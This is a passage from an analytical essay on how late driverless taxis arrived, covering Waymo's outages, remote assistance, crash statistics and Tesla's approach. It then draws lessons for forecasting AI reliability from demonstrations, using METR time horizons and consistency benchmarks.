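In a statement quoted by Brooks, Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small. The checks had worked well in smaller outages. As the December outage went on, Waymo suspended its service in the area and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It also began updating the whole fleet so that each car would have information about an outage and could pass dark signals more decisively.

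Brooks compares the checks to a debugging feature that engineers forgot to remove after early tests, and points out that Waymo was solving the problem by removing a safety measure. His first point seems right. A check that takes a few seconds when ten cars need it can stop traffic when hundreds do, and Waymo could have worked that out from the size of its fleet and the number of its staff. Whether the fix was safe depends on how often the staff had corrected the cars rather than agreed with them. If they nearly always agreed, the checks were delaying the cars and adding very little safety.

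Average failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of many cars failing at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once a year on a random day, the city has about three stuck cars a day and little disruption. The annual rate would be the same if all 1,000 got stuck on one evening, but fire engines could not get through. Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but they do not all depend on the same office for guidance.

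Waymo's cars share software and remote staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct this. American school buses stop many times a day, with flashing red lights and usually a sign that swings out from the side, and every learner driver has to know to stop for them. A fault in shared software can endanger children wherever the fleet operates, rather than on the one route where a human driver misunderstands the rule, although the company can also correct it everywhere at once.

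A company can also withdraw all its cars from a type of road. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in spring 2026 and resumed more than two months later, at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to 288,000 in July and August, and suggests that the pause was one cause. Freeway access returned gradually, and in September the service averaged 357,000 rides a week. A taxi firm with human drivers would be very unlikely to lose all its freeway trips for that long, so a forecast for a driverless service should allow for interruptions as well as steady growth.

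### How much was rarity to blame?

The long tail of rare situations explains only some of these failures, such as those involving the pedestrian thrown in front of the Cruise taxi and the citywide power cut. Trucks turning across traffic, people crossing between junctions and stopped school buses are ordinary, and companies could have prepared for them without driving millions of miles to discover them.

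A common situation can cause a rare crash if a human operator usually corrects the software's errors. If a car's software misjudges one jaywalker in 100, and its operator misses one in 100 of those errors, the car will hit one jaywalker in 10,000. Outsiders who hear only about the crash may think something extraordinary caused it, because they don't see the regular errors that the operator corrected. Engineers can find such a fault in their records of takeovers long before anyone is hurt. In Tempe the operator was the main safeguard, and she was looking away for a third of the time.

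Defenders of the long-tail explanation could reply that Williston and Tempe are unfair tests of it, because it is meant to explain why a car that drives well almost all the time is still not good enough. Neither system had reached that stage. Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic, and Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles between interventions. Investigations are also a skewed sample. The NTSB examines deaths, not the thousands of odd problems that engineers quietly fix, and investigators are more likely to find bad management when they are looking for someone to hold responsible.

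The Cruise and Waymo cars were carrying passengers without a safety driver, and two of their failures began with something unusual. How much harm followed depended on decisions the companies had already made, such as letting a car move after a collision without checking beneath it, or keeping a confirmation check that remote staff could not handle at scale. Waymo's failures around school buses involved a common situation, one that occurs on ordinary streets every school morning. Its cars were still mishandling it at the time of the recall, after driving well over 100 million miles with no one in the driver's seat.

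## When did driverless cars arrive, and in what form?

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. That was within the period many forecasters had named, but the service covered only part of the Phoenix area. More than four years later, Waymo still served only three metropolitan areas, and most of its early rivals had left the business.

### The companies that gave up

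In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, the company run by Chris Urmson. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary the next year, and Argo AI, a start-up funded by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Brooks recalls that Cruise was the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major American city. Cruise stopped carrying passengers after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors disbanded it in December 2024. Brooks still sees Cruise's old cars around San Francisco with people driving them, and guesses that General Motors is collecting data for a Level 3 system.

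A company with promising software could still give up, because it had to pay engineers, safety drivers and remote staff for years before it could collect many fares. Brooks puts the revenue of Waymo, the leader, at only about $350 million a year around the end of 2025, against the $5.6 billion it had raised to expand. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo arranged another $5 billion in loans in September 2026.

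### How Waymo removed the driver

Google's engineers originally planned a system that would drive on highways and hand control back to the owner when necessary. In 2013 they filmed testers using their phones and putting on makeup at highway speeds, and one tester fell asleep. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, showed the films to journalists in 2017 and called the findings "pretty scary". He said people struggled to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness", according to AutoTrader.ca's *Waymo Drops Assisted Driving After Testers Found Napping* (2017). Days after the engineers caught the sleeping tester, the project gave up driver assistance and focused on cars that would never need a human to take over.

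The decision was expensive because Google had nothing to sell until its software could drive without human supervision in at least one place. Tesla could sell Autopilot from 2015 because it relied on customers to catch the mistakes. But the films were a good guide to what would happen when people supervised a car that usually drove well, as the deaths at Williston and Tempe later confirmed.

Waymo made the job easier by choosing small areas and preparing for them. Before it opens a service, it records a detailed map of the streets, much as Stanford's engineers did for Junior. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the map as a kind of memory that lets the car's computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The cars also carry lidar, which measures the shapes of objects with lasers, cameras, which capture signs and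 the colour of traffic lights, and radar, which tracks movement through rain, fog and dust.

Waymo's software once consisted of many separate programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting green lights. The company gradually replaced them with a few large neural networks. A separate system checks each path that the main software proposes and can block one that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. Another model, trained on pictures and text, helps interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic after a crash. It only provides hints to the driving software, because it is too slow to control the car.

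Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* outlines twelve criteria that the company applies before a major change, such as new software, a new city or a new vehicle. Staff combine test results with expert judgement because no single measure is enough, and internal safety committees oversee the decision. Waymo published an earlier account of its safety process in 2020, before it opened the Phoenix service.

Waymo could not drive the hundreds of millions of miles that RAND estimated were needed to demonstrate safety before it removed the safety drivers. Instead, it removes them when it predicts that the remaining risk is acceptable, then compares the crashes that follow with its prediction. The weakness of this approach is that Waymo both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether its cars meet it. The company acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make this decision.

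### Fifteen metropolitan areas

Waymo served three areas in January 2025 and five at the end of that year, then expanded much faster in 2026. Herger counted 13 areas on 1 September (*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026), although Compton gave 14 a day later. By 20 October there were 15 (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). Waymo does not always open a new city to everyone at once. It had been carrying riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa for weeks or months before it opened the service there to anyone who downloaded the app, on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

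Waymo added ten areas in ten months, which suggests that mapping was not its main obstacle, although critics of detailed maps often treat it that way. But most of the new services are small. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. Bloomberg estimated, in figures Herger reproduces, that more than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, so the three oldest areas had about two-thirds of the fleet. Houston and Orlando had little more than 50 each. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

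The service areas also vary in size, from about 350 square miles around Phoenix to 50 in Houston. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. The 1,528,823 rides in September were 50% more than in September 2025, but the 4.08 million rides in the third quarter were 3% fewer than in the second. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas.

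Driverless travel is still a tiny part of American driving. Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to about 263 million at the end of June 2026. In the first half of 2026, Americans drove about 18,000 miles for every mile Waymo's cars drove in those four areas.

Nearly all of Waymo's experience also comes from places with little snow. Denver, where service opened in September, is an exception, so the winter of 2026–27 should be a much harder test of whether people can rely on it in bad weather.

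### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers compared the number of crashes that the company must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets in the same areas. They also separated crashes into eleven types. Crashes that injured somebody at junctions were 96% less common than the human benchmark. Waymo reports that crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and that the reduction was 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

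*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier peer-reviewed comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The smaller reduction in police-reported crashes makes sense if many of them are minor collisions that the other driver causes, since even good software cannot always prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

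Waymo has since updated its figures to cover 271 million miles through June 2026 in five areas, the fifth being Atlanta. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and its safety data page gives the same figure for airbag and serious-injury crashes. Dividing each figure by the percentage reduction gives the approximate number of crashes on which it is based. The intervals in the last column, calculated from those totals, account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

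| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The figure for serious injuries depends on about three crashes, so a few more would change it noticeably. But luck is very unlikely to explain a difference between 3 crashes and 58.

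These comparisons call for caution mainly because Waymo produced them and has much to gain from them. However, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance at that mileage, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), though Waymo has driven far less there than in its three oldest areas.

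Insurance claims provide another check because they depend on who has to pay for the damage. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The second comparison partly answers the objection that the average human driver has an older car, but not the objection that the average includes drunk drivers.

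Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. Waymo partly accounts for this by comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, but the results cannot be extended to places where Waymo does not drive.

Driving empty must lower Waymo's injury figures somewhat, even if its cars avoid no more crashes than human drivers do. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt, but nobody was aboard for nearly half of Waymo's Californian miles in the summer of 2026. The effect is probably modest, because crashes that inflated an airbag fell by the same 82%.

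Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Waymo reported 201 collisions to California's transport regulator in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so this figure can't be compared directly with the insurers' rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

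Waymo's record on deaths is harder to judge. The company must have passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles in July 2026, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and RAND counted deaths regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million.

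Waymo therefore cannot yet meet RAND's test for deaths, though given its record on serious injuries, its death rate seems unlikely to be higher than that of human drivers. Koopman's objection also applies, because the company has changed its software many times while driving those miles.

### Is a car with remote helpers driverless?

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Waymo's service looks like Level 4 from the outside but is "somewhat less than that in reality", because people remotely help the cars in situations they cannot handle. He added that companies did not advertise how often this happened, and that it was believed to be every few miles.

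California's figures suggest that help is much rarer than that. Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calculates as 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. If stops are equally common with and without a rider, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles would have about a 2% chance of experiencing one. The regulator's figure covers stops, so it may miss advice that staff send to a moving car.

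One reply to Brooks is that the helpers advise the cars and do not drive them. The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* makes this case in response to alarmed news coverage of a congressional hearing, where lawmakers questioned Waymo's safety chief about remote staff, some of them in the Philippines. The article quotes Waymo's explanation that a car often sends its helper a multiple-choice question. The helper can also mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software decides whether to accept the suggestion, and it controls the steering and brakes throughout.

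A reader replied by quoting a safety plan that Waymo filed in California in October 2025. According to the quotation, some remote staff can move a car themselves, at very low speed over a very short distance. SAE International would class that as remote driving, so it is not quite right to say that Waymo's remote staff never drive the cars.

Brooks illustrates how much judgement a helper can contribute with an incident on his own steep street in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load for Brooks's house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past the truck. Brooks had to make the car back up three times by walking at it. Eventually it turned round and left the way it had come, and he infers that a helper had told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move and would have turned round.

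If Brooks is right, the human made the hardest decision in that encounter, even though the software did all the steering. The more worrying part came earlier, when the car tried to pass without detecting that it needed help, because a remote helper can do nothing about a danger the car fails to detect.

Waymo's taxis are driverless by the definition used here, because nobody in the car is ready to take over. Nobody watches each car remotely either, so the software has to handle every sudden danger by itself. But the service as a whole still depends on people, as Brooks argues. Besides the remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open, and it needs others to clean and charge the cars.

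Remote assistance seems to require little labour. California's total averages about 73 stops an hour. If each took a helper five minutes, about six people could handle the average load for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars, though Waymo would need many more for busy periods and emergencies. The rate of stops per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, so Waymo's software did not become more independent over the summer.

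### Tesla's different approach

Tesla is trying to reach driverless operation by starting with driver assistance, an approach Google abandoned in 2013. Tesla sold its system to the public, collected data from customers' cars and kept improving the software. Its cars use cameras without lidar, and a single neural network turns the images directly into steering and braking. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Wayve and Waabi as other companies that use such end-to-end systems.

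Waymo calls this approach a "false summit". A car that needs less and less supervision may seem close to full autonomy before its makers have found out how it behaves when nobody corrects its mistakes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He also argued that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss.

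Tesla can now cite driverless rides in defense of its approach. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using no more than a dozen cars, each with a supervisor. In January 2026 Brooks judged that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. By November 2026 Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers because of California's rules. Some of the taxis in Austin and Dallas were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

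The unsupervised share of this driving is less certain. Tesla announced on 3 September that its taxis had driven more than a million miles without a supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not explain whether this included supervised rides or testing (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

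Tesla's total of 10 million miles probably includes supervised miles, since the company had good reason to use the word "unsupervised" again if it applied. If all the miles were unsupervised, Tesla's taxis must have averaged about 100,000 such miles a day from early September, roughly six times their pace in August. A fleet of 1,300 cars could do that with 77 miles a day each. Without knowing how many miles were supervised, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

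Tesla has grown quickly. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, nearly all with safety drivers. But Tesla started with much better AI and a decade of work on driver assistance, so the comparison does not show which approach is better. The approaches are also more alike than the companies suggest. Waymo now uses a few large neural networks, and both companies restrict their driverless taxis to chosen areas.

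Waymo's criticism of Tesla is still strongest for privately owned cars. Tesla has sold cars with the promise of full self-driving since October 2016, but the system its customers use is still Level 2. On 21 October 2026, the company postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027. Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that for the past decade Tesla had usually given the end of the following year as the date.

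### Zoox and the Chinese services

Amazon's Zoox designed its own vehicle, which has no driver's controls. In January 2026 it was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Brooks estimated that Zoox was about two years behind Waymo.

China has driverless taxis too. Baidu began charging for rides without a safety driver in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, more than three years after the date it had given for public rides in driverless cars. Pony.ai and WeRide run similar services. As in America, these companies started in chosen districts and then expanded.

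### How late were they?

The delay depends on which product the forecaster meant.

| Product | Forecast date | Arrival in the United States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in part of one metropolitan area | 2017 to 2020 | October 2020 | Up to about three years |
| Driverless taxis in ten cities | July 2023, in Christiano's bets | Between January and August 2026 | Two and a half to three years |
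| A private car that drives anywhere | 2017 to 2020 | Not on sale in December 2026 | Six to nine years so far |

How late driverless cars were depends on what forecasters had expected for 2020. The limited taxi service in suburban Chandler was hardly late at all, but service in a busy city centre took longer. By January 2025, Waymo's San Francisco service was close to what people had pictured, which makes it four or five years late.

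When Christiano lost his bets in July 2023, he estimated that reaching ten cities would take about two and a half more years, until the beginning of 2026. Waymo had five cities by then and passed ten before September, so his revised estimate was at most eight months too early. Reaching ten cities took about ten years from his first bets in April 2016, instead of the seven those bets allowed. It would have taken longer if the bets had required the service to be open to everybody or to cover most of each city.

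Nobody yet knows how late the privately owned driverless car will be. Even if Tesla meets its new date, its customers may at first be able to stop supervising only in certain places or conditions. Such a car would be Level 4, but it would not fulfill the promise that an owner could fall asleep at the wheel anywhere and wake up at the destination.

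## What does the episode teach about forecasting from an AI system's best performance?

Most forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 relied on the inference that if a system has done something hard, people will be able to depend on it within a few years. People infer the same about other AI systems, and sometimes they are right. But the inference depends on three premises that forecasters rarely state: the tasks in the demonstration must be typical of the tasks in use, the system must fail rarely enough for its intended use, and progress must continue at the same pace.

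### What the inference takes for granted

Self-driving demonstrations were seldom typical of everyday driving. Delphi's car drove itself for 99% of the way across the United States, but a human drove on city streets, where taxis do most of their driving. Otto's truck drove itself only on an interstate, after midnight. A demonstration can be unrepresentative even when its organiser isn't trying to flatter the system. DARPA had nothing to sell, but it tested cars in a mock town without pedestrians.

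How rarely a system must fail depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success saves *S* hours of work and a failure costs *C* hours. Using the system pays on average if its success rate is higher than *C*/(*S* + *C*). If a success saves one hour and a failure wastes ten minutes, the system is worth using at any success rate above 14%. If a failure takes 1,000 hours to put right, the success rate has to be above 99.9%. (The formula counts only costs that somebody can express in hours, so it is no guide to acceptable deaths.)

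Driving software that is good enough for a car whose owner is ready to brake can fail far too often for a car with no driver. People who were impressed by driver assistance and expected driverless cars to follow soon were judging driverless cars by a failure rate that was acceptable for driver assistance.

Progress also slowed. Google's test cars went about four times as far between disengagements in 2016 as in 2015, but only slightly further in 2017 than in 2016.

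Even a dependable system needs other things, such as permits and staff, before people can use it. Waymo took about five years to expand from one metropolitan area to five, and Cruise lost its permit partly because of what it had told regulators. Dreyfus, Brooks and Mitchell had all criticised some form of forecasting from early success, mainly because they doubted the machines' abilities rather than because they expected trouble with permits or staffing.

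### Who applies the lesson to current AI?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving for five years, says that many of his intuitions about AI come from that time. In the interview in which he described the march of nines, he called himself "very unimpressed by demos", especially those prepared for show. He gives a little more credit to a demonstration he can interact with, presumably because he can choose some of the tasks, but he still wants to see the product.

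Karpathy expects a long wait wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in much of software engineering. A hobbyist can tolerate bugs in a program written by AI, but a bug in a program that handles personal records could leak the details of millions of people. He therefore thinks programmers should be about as careful as the makers of self-driving cars.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which models have improved rapidly. In Kapoor and colleagues' own project, AI agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

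Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared it to electricity and the internet. But they think people and organisations will take longer to change than the technology, so an AI system could be dependable and still take years to spread. One obstacle they mention is public resistance to self-driving cars, a technology that is safer than human drivers.

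Two other tests from November 2026 support the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI capabilities, asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff did not consider any of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two topped its index of AI capabilities.

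These results are good evidence of a gap, but they come from a single month, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing. Epoch's standard is also demanding, so a model that falls short of a good employee may still save that employee a lot of time.

### How much depends on the success rate?

METR's best-known measure rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America reports a doubling every four months.

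METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR finds a model's horizon. METR fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. According to a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes.

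Those two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. Its usual form is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, *b* is about 0.81. The last two rows of the table extend the curve to higher success rates.

| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 | Source |
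|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

GPT-5 is now far behind the best models, but the table shows how much a forecast can depend on the success rate it assumes. If the curve kept its shape while the horizons doubled, models would need about eight more doublings to reach a 99% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. That would take nearly five years at one doubling every seven months, or a little under three at one every four. Someone who saw GPT-5 complete such a task and expected dependable performance the next year would be years too early, even if the trend continued as predicted.

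The calculated rows are rough. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that a simpler method, which estimates horizons from a benchmark's overall score, can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

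Some doublings are therefore harder than others. By Fithian's analysis, a model can get from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Distance was a similarly flawed measure of progress in the desert races, because the cars' rapid gain in miles came partly from getting past one hairpin bend.

The newest models are also hard to place on the scale. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

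Horizons look much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated models' 80% horizons from benchmark results and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their internal work. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that OpenAI's agents achieved an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

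OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success fell only from 80% to 46% as the tasks became about 15 times as long, so many of the failures probably had little to do with length. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

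Naam lists the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which would make an internal 80% horizon look very short. If nobody could meet 15% of the requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The benchmark figures in the comparison are also Naam's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error could remove a factor of 33.

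### Easy questions, sixteen times

Long tasks give a model many chances to go wrong. To measure how consistently models do simple tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 questions that they considered easy for people (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants.

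The Google researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question. They then calculated how often a model was right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries in a set, with four tries at each variant in a group. The last column of the table shows what the second rate would be if a model's errors occurred at random.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were random |
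|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on one try and by 29 points when all sixteen tries had to be right.

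All the models did better over 16 tries than they would have if their errors had been random, because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Similarly, a car that misreads the same junction every morning may suit someone who never uses that junction, but a second try is unlikely to help someone who does. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try, and giving it four tries at each question raised the chance of at least one right answer only to 97.9%.

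Success on one question was also a weak predictor of success on the next. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four variants, it usually made them all on one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. Some wrong answers came from treating an altered riddle as the familiar version. A person who solved three variants would probably solve the fourth, so people who see a machine succeed at one task tend to expect too much of it at similar ones.

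People are also poor judges of which tasks will be difficult for a model. Across 19 kinds of question, the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. So a demonstration that looks impressive because the task is hard for people may be little evidence of how well the system does tasks that look simple.

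When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before answering, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. A forecaster who extrapolated from the improvement in mathematics would have been far too optimistic about vision.

The scores don't measure everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. A company making a promotional film does the reverse and picks tasks on which its system succeeds, and the film doesn't show the failure rate on ordinary work either. Almost all the models in the final test came out after the researchers had written the questions, so those models played no part in that first selection. But the researchers did use the tested models' answers to audit the questions and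 decide which variants to drop.

People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. That figure overstates human accuracy because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people got right. The best models beat the average person on a single try. Nobody tested whether people would give 16 correct answers in a row, so the study does not show that models are less consistent than people.

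### Work that somebody can check

Paul Christiano lost his bets on driverless taxis, but he thinks other people have drawn too broad a lesson from the delay. He argued in 2023 that driving depends on vigilance more than most tasks do. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and a driver's main job is to avoid a mistake in the few hard ones. A driver also makes a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them.

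Most jobs are different from driving. A programmer can write tests, reread the code and try again before anyone uses it. In many kinds of work, Christiano added, the exceptional moments are opportunities, so somebody who misses a few of them is still useful. He therefore saw little reason to expect unreliability to hold back AI programmers as much as it had held back cars.

He also rejected the idea that driving was easy and that AI should have mastered it long before engineering or science. Evolution has made people extremely good at seeing the world and reacting to it quickly, so driving may feel easy to them and still be harder for a machine than a scientist's job. If so, a long delay in self-driving cars does not imply an even longer one for AI scientists.

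Checking each step can make a system much more likely to complete a long job correctly. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the system does each one correctly 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. Without checks, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the system then corrects them, only one step in 1,000 has an uncorrected error, and the chance rises to 0.999 to the 100th power, or about 90%.

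| Share of errors caught and corrected | 100-step job finished correctly | 1,000-step job finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

In Karpathy's terms, a check that catches nine errors in ten adds one nine of reliability. His team at Tesla took about two years to gain each nine, while a programmer may be able to write a useful test in an afternoon. Correcting the errors also takes little work, because a 100-step job contains only one on average. But with the same check, a job ten times as long has only a 37% chance of success, about the same as the 100-step job without it.

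In mathematics a single success can be enough, because a proof only has to be found once. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A system that found a correct proof once in 55 attempts would be extremely valuable, because the computer would reject the other 54, whereas a car with the same success rate would be useless as a taxi. For work of this kind, a system's best performance is a good guide to what it can contribute.

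Christiano's argument is convincing when checks are accurate, take little effort and happen early enough, but any of these conditions can fail. Karpathy's example of leaked records shows how a programming error can pass the tests and cause damage before anyone notices. When a research organisation asks for a good new evaluation, the answer can't be marked automatically, and METR's results suggest that current models are not very good at judging such work.

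A check can also miss the same errors as the system. The calculation above assumes that a system can correct an error once somebody points it out, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results show that some errors persist across repeated attempts. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Asking the same model again would not have helped with those, so a useful check has to come from a different source, such as a test, another kind of model or a person.

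People are bad at checking a system that is nearly always right. Google's testers put on makeup at highway speeds in 2013, and the operator of Uber's car in Tempe had a television show playing. Someone who approves AI-written code all day could become careless in the same way, though with code there is time for a second person to review it.

Driving and office work are also more alike than they first seem. Waymo made driving dependable partly by adding checks of the kind that Christiano expects in other jobs. A separate system can block the main software's planned path, and the cars can stop and get advice from a remote worker. This suggests that developers can sometimes change a task to suit an imperfect system, as well as improve the system.

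Christiano did accept one general lesson from cars. He thinks there is a large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, and that people who look only at benchmark results underestimate it.

### Forecasting from weak performance

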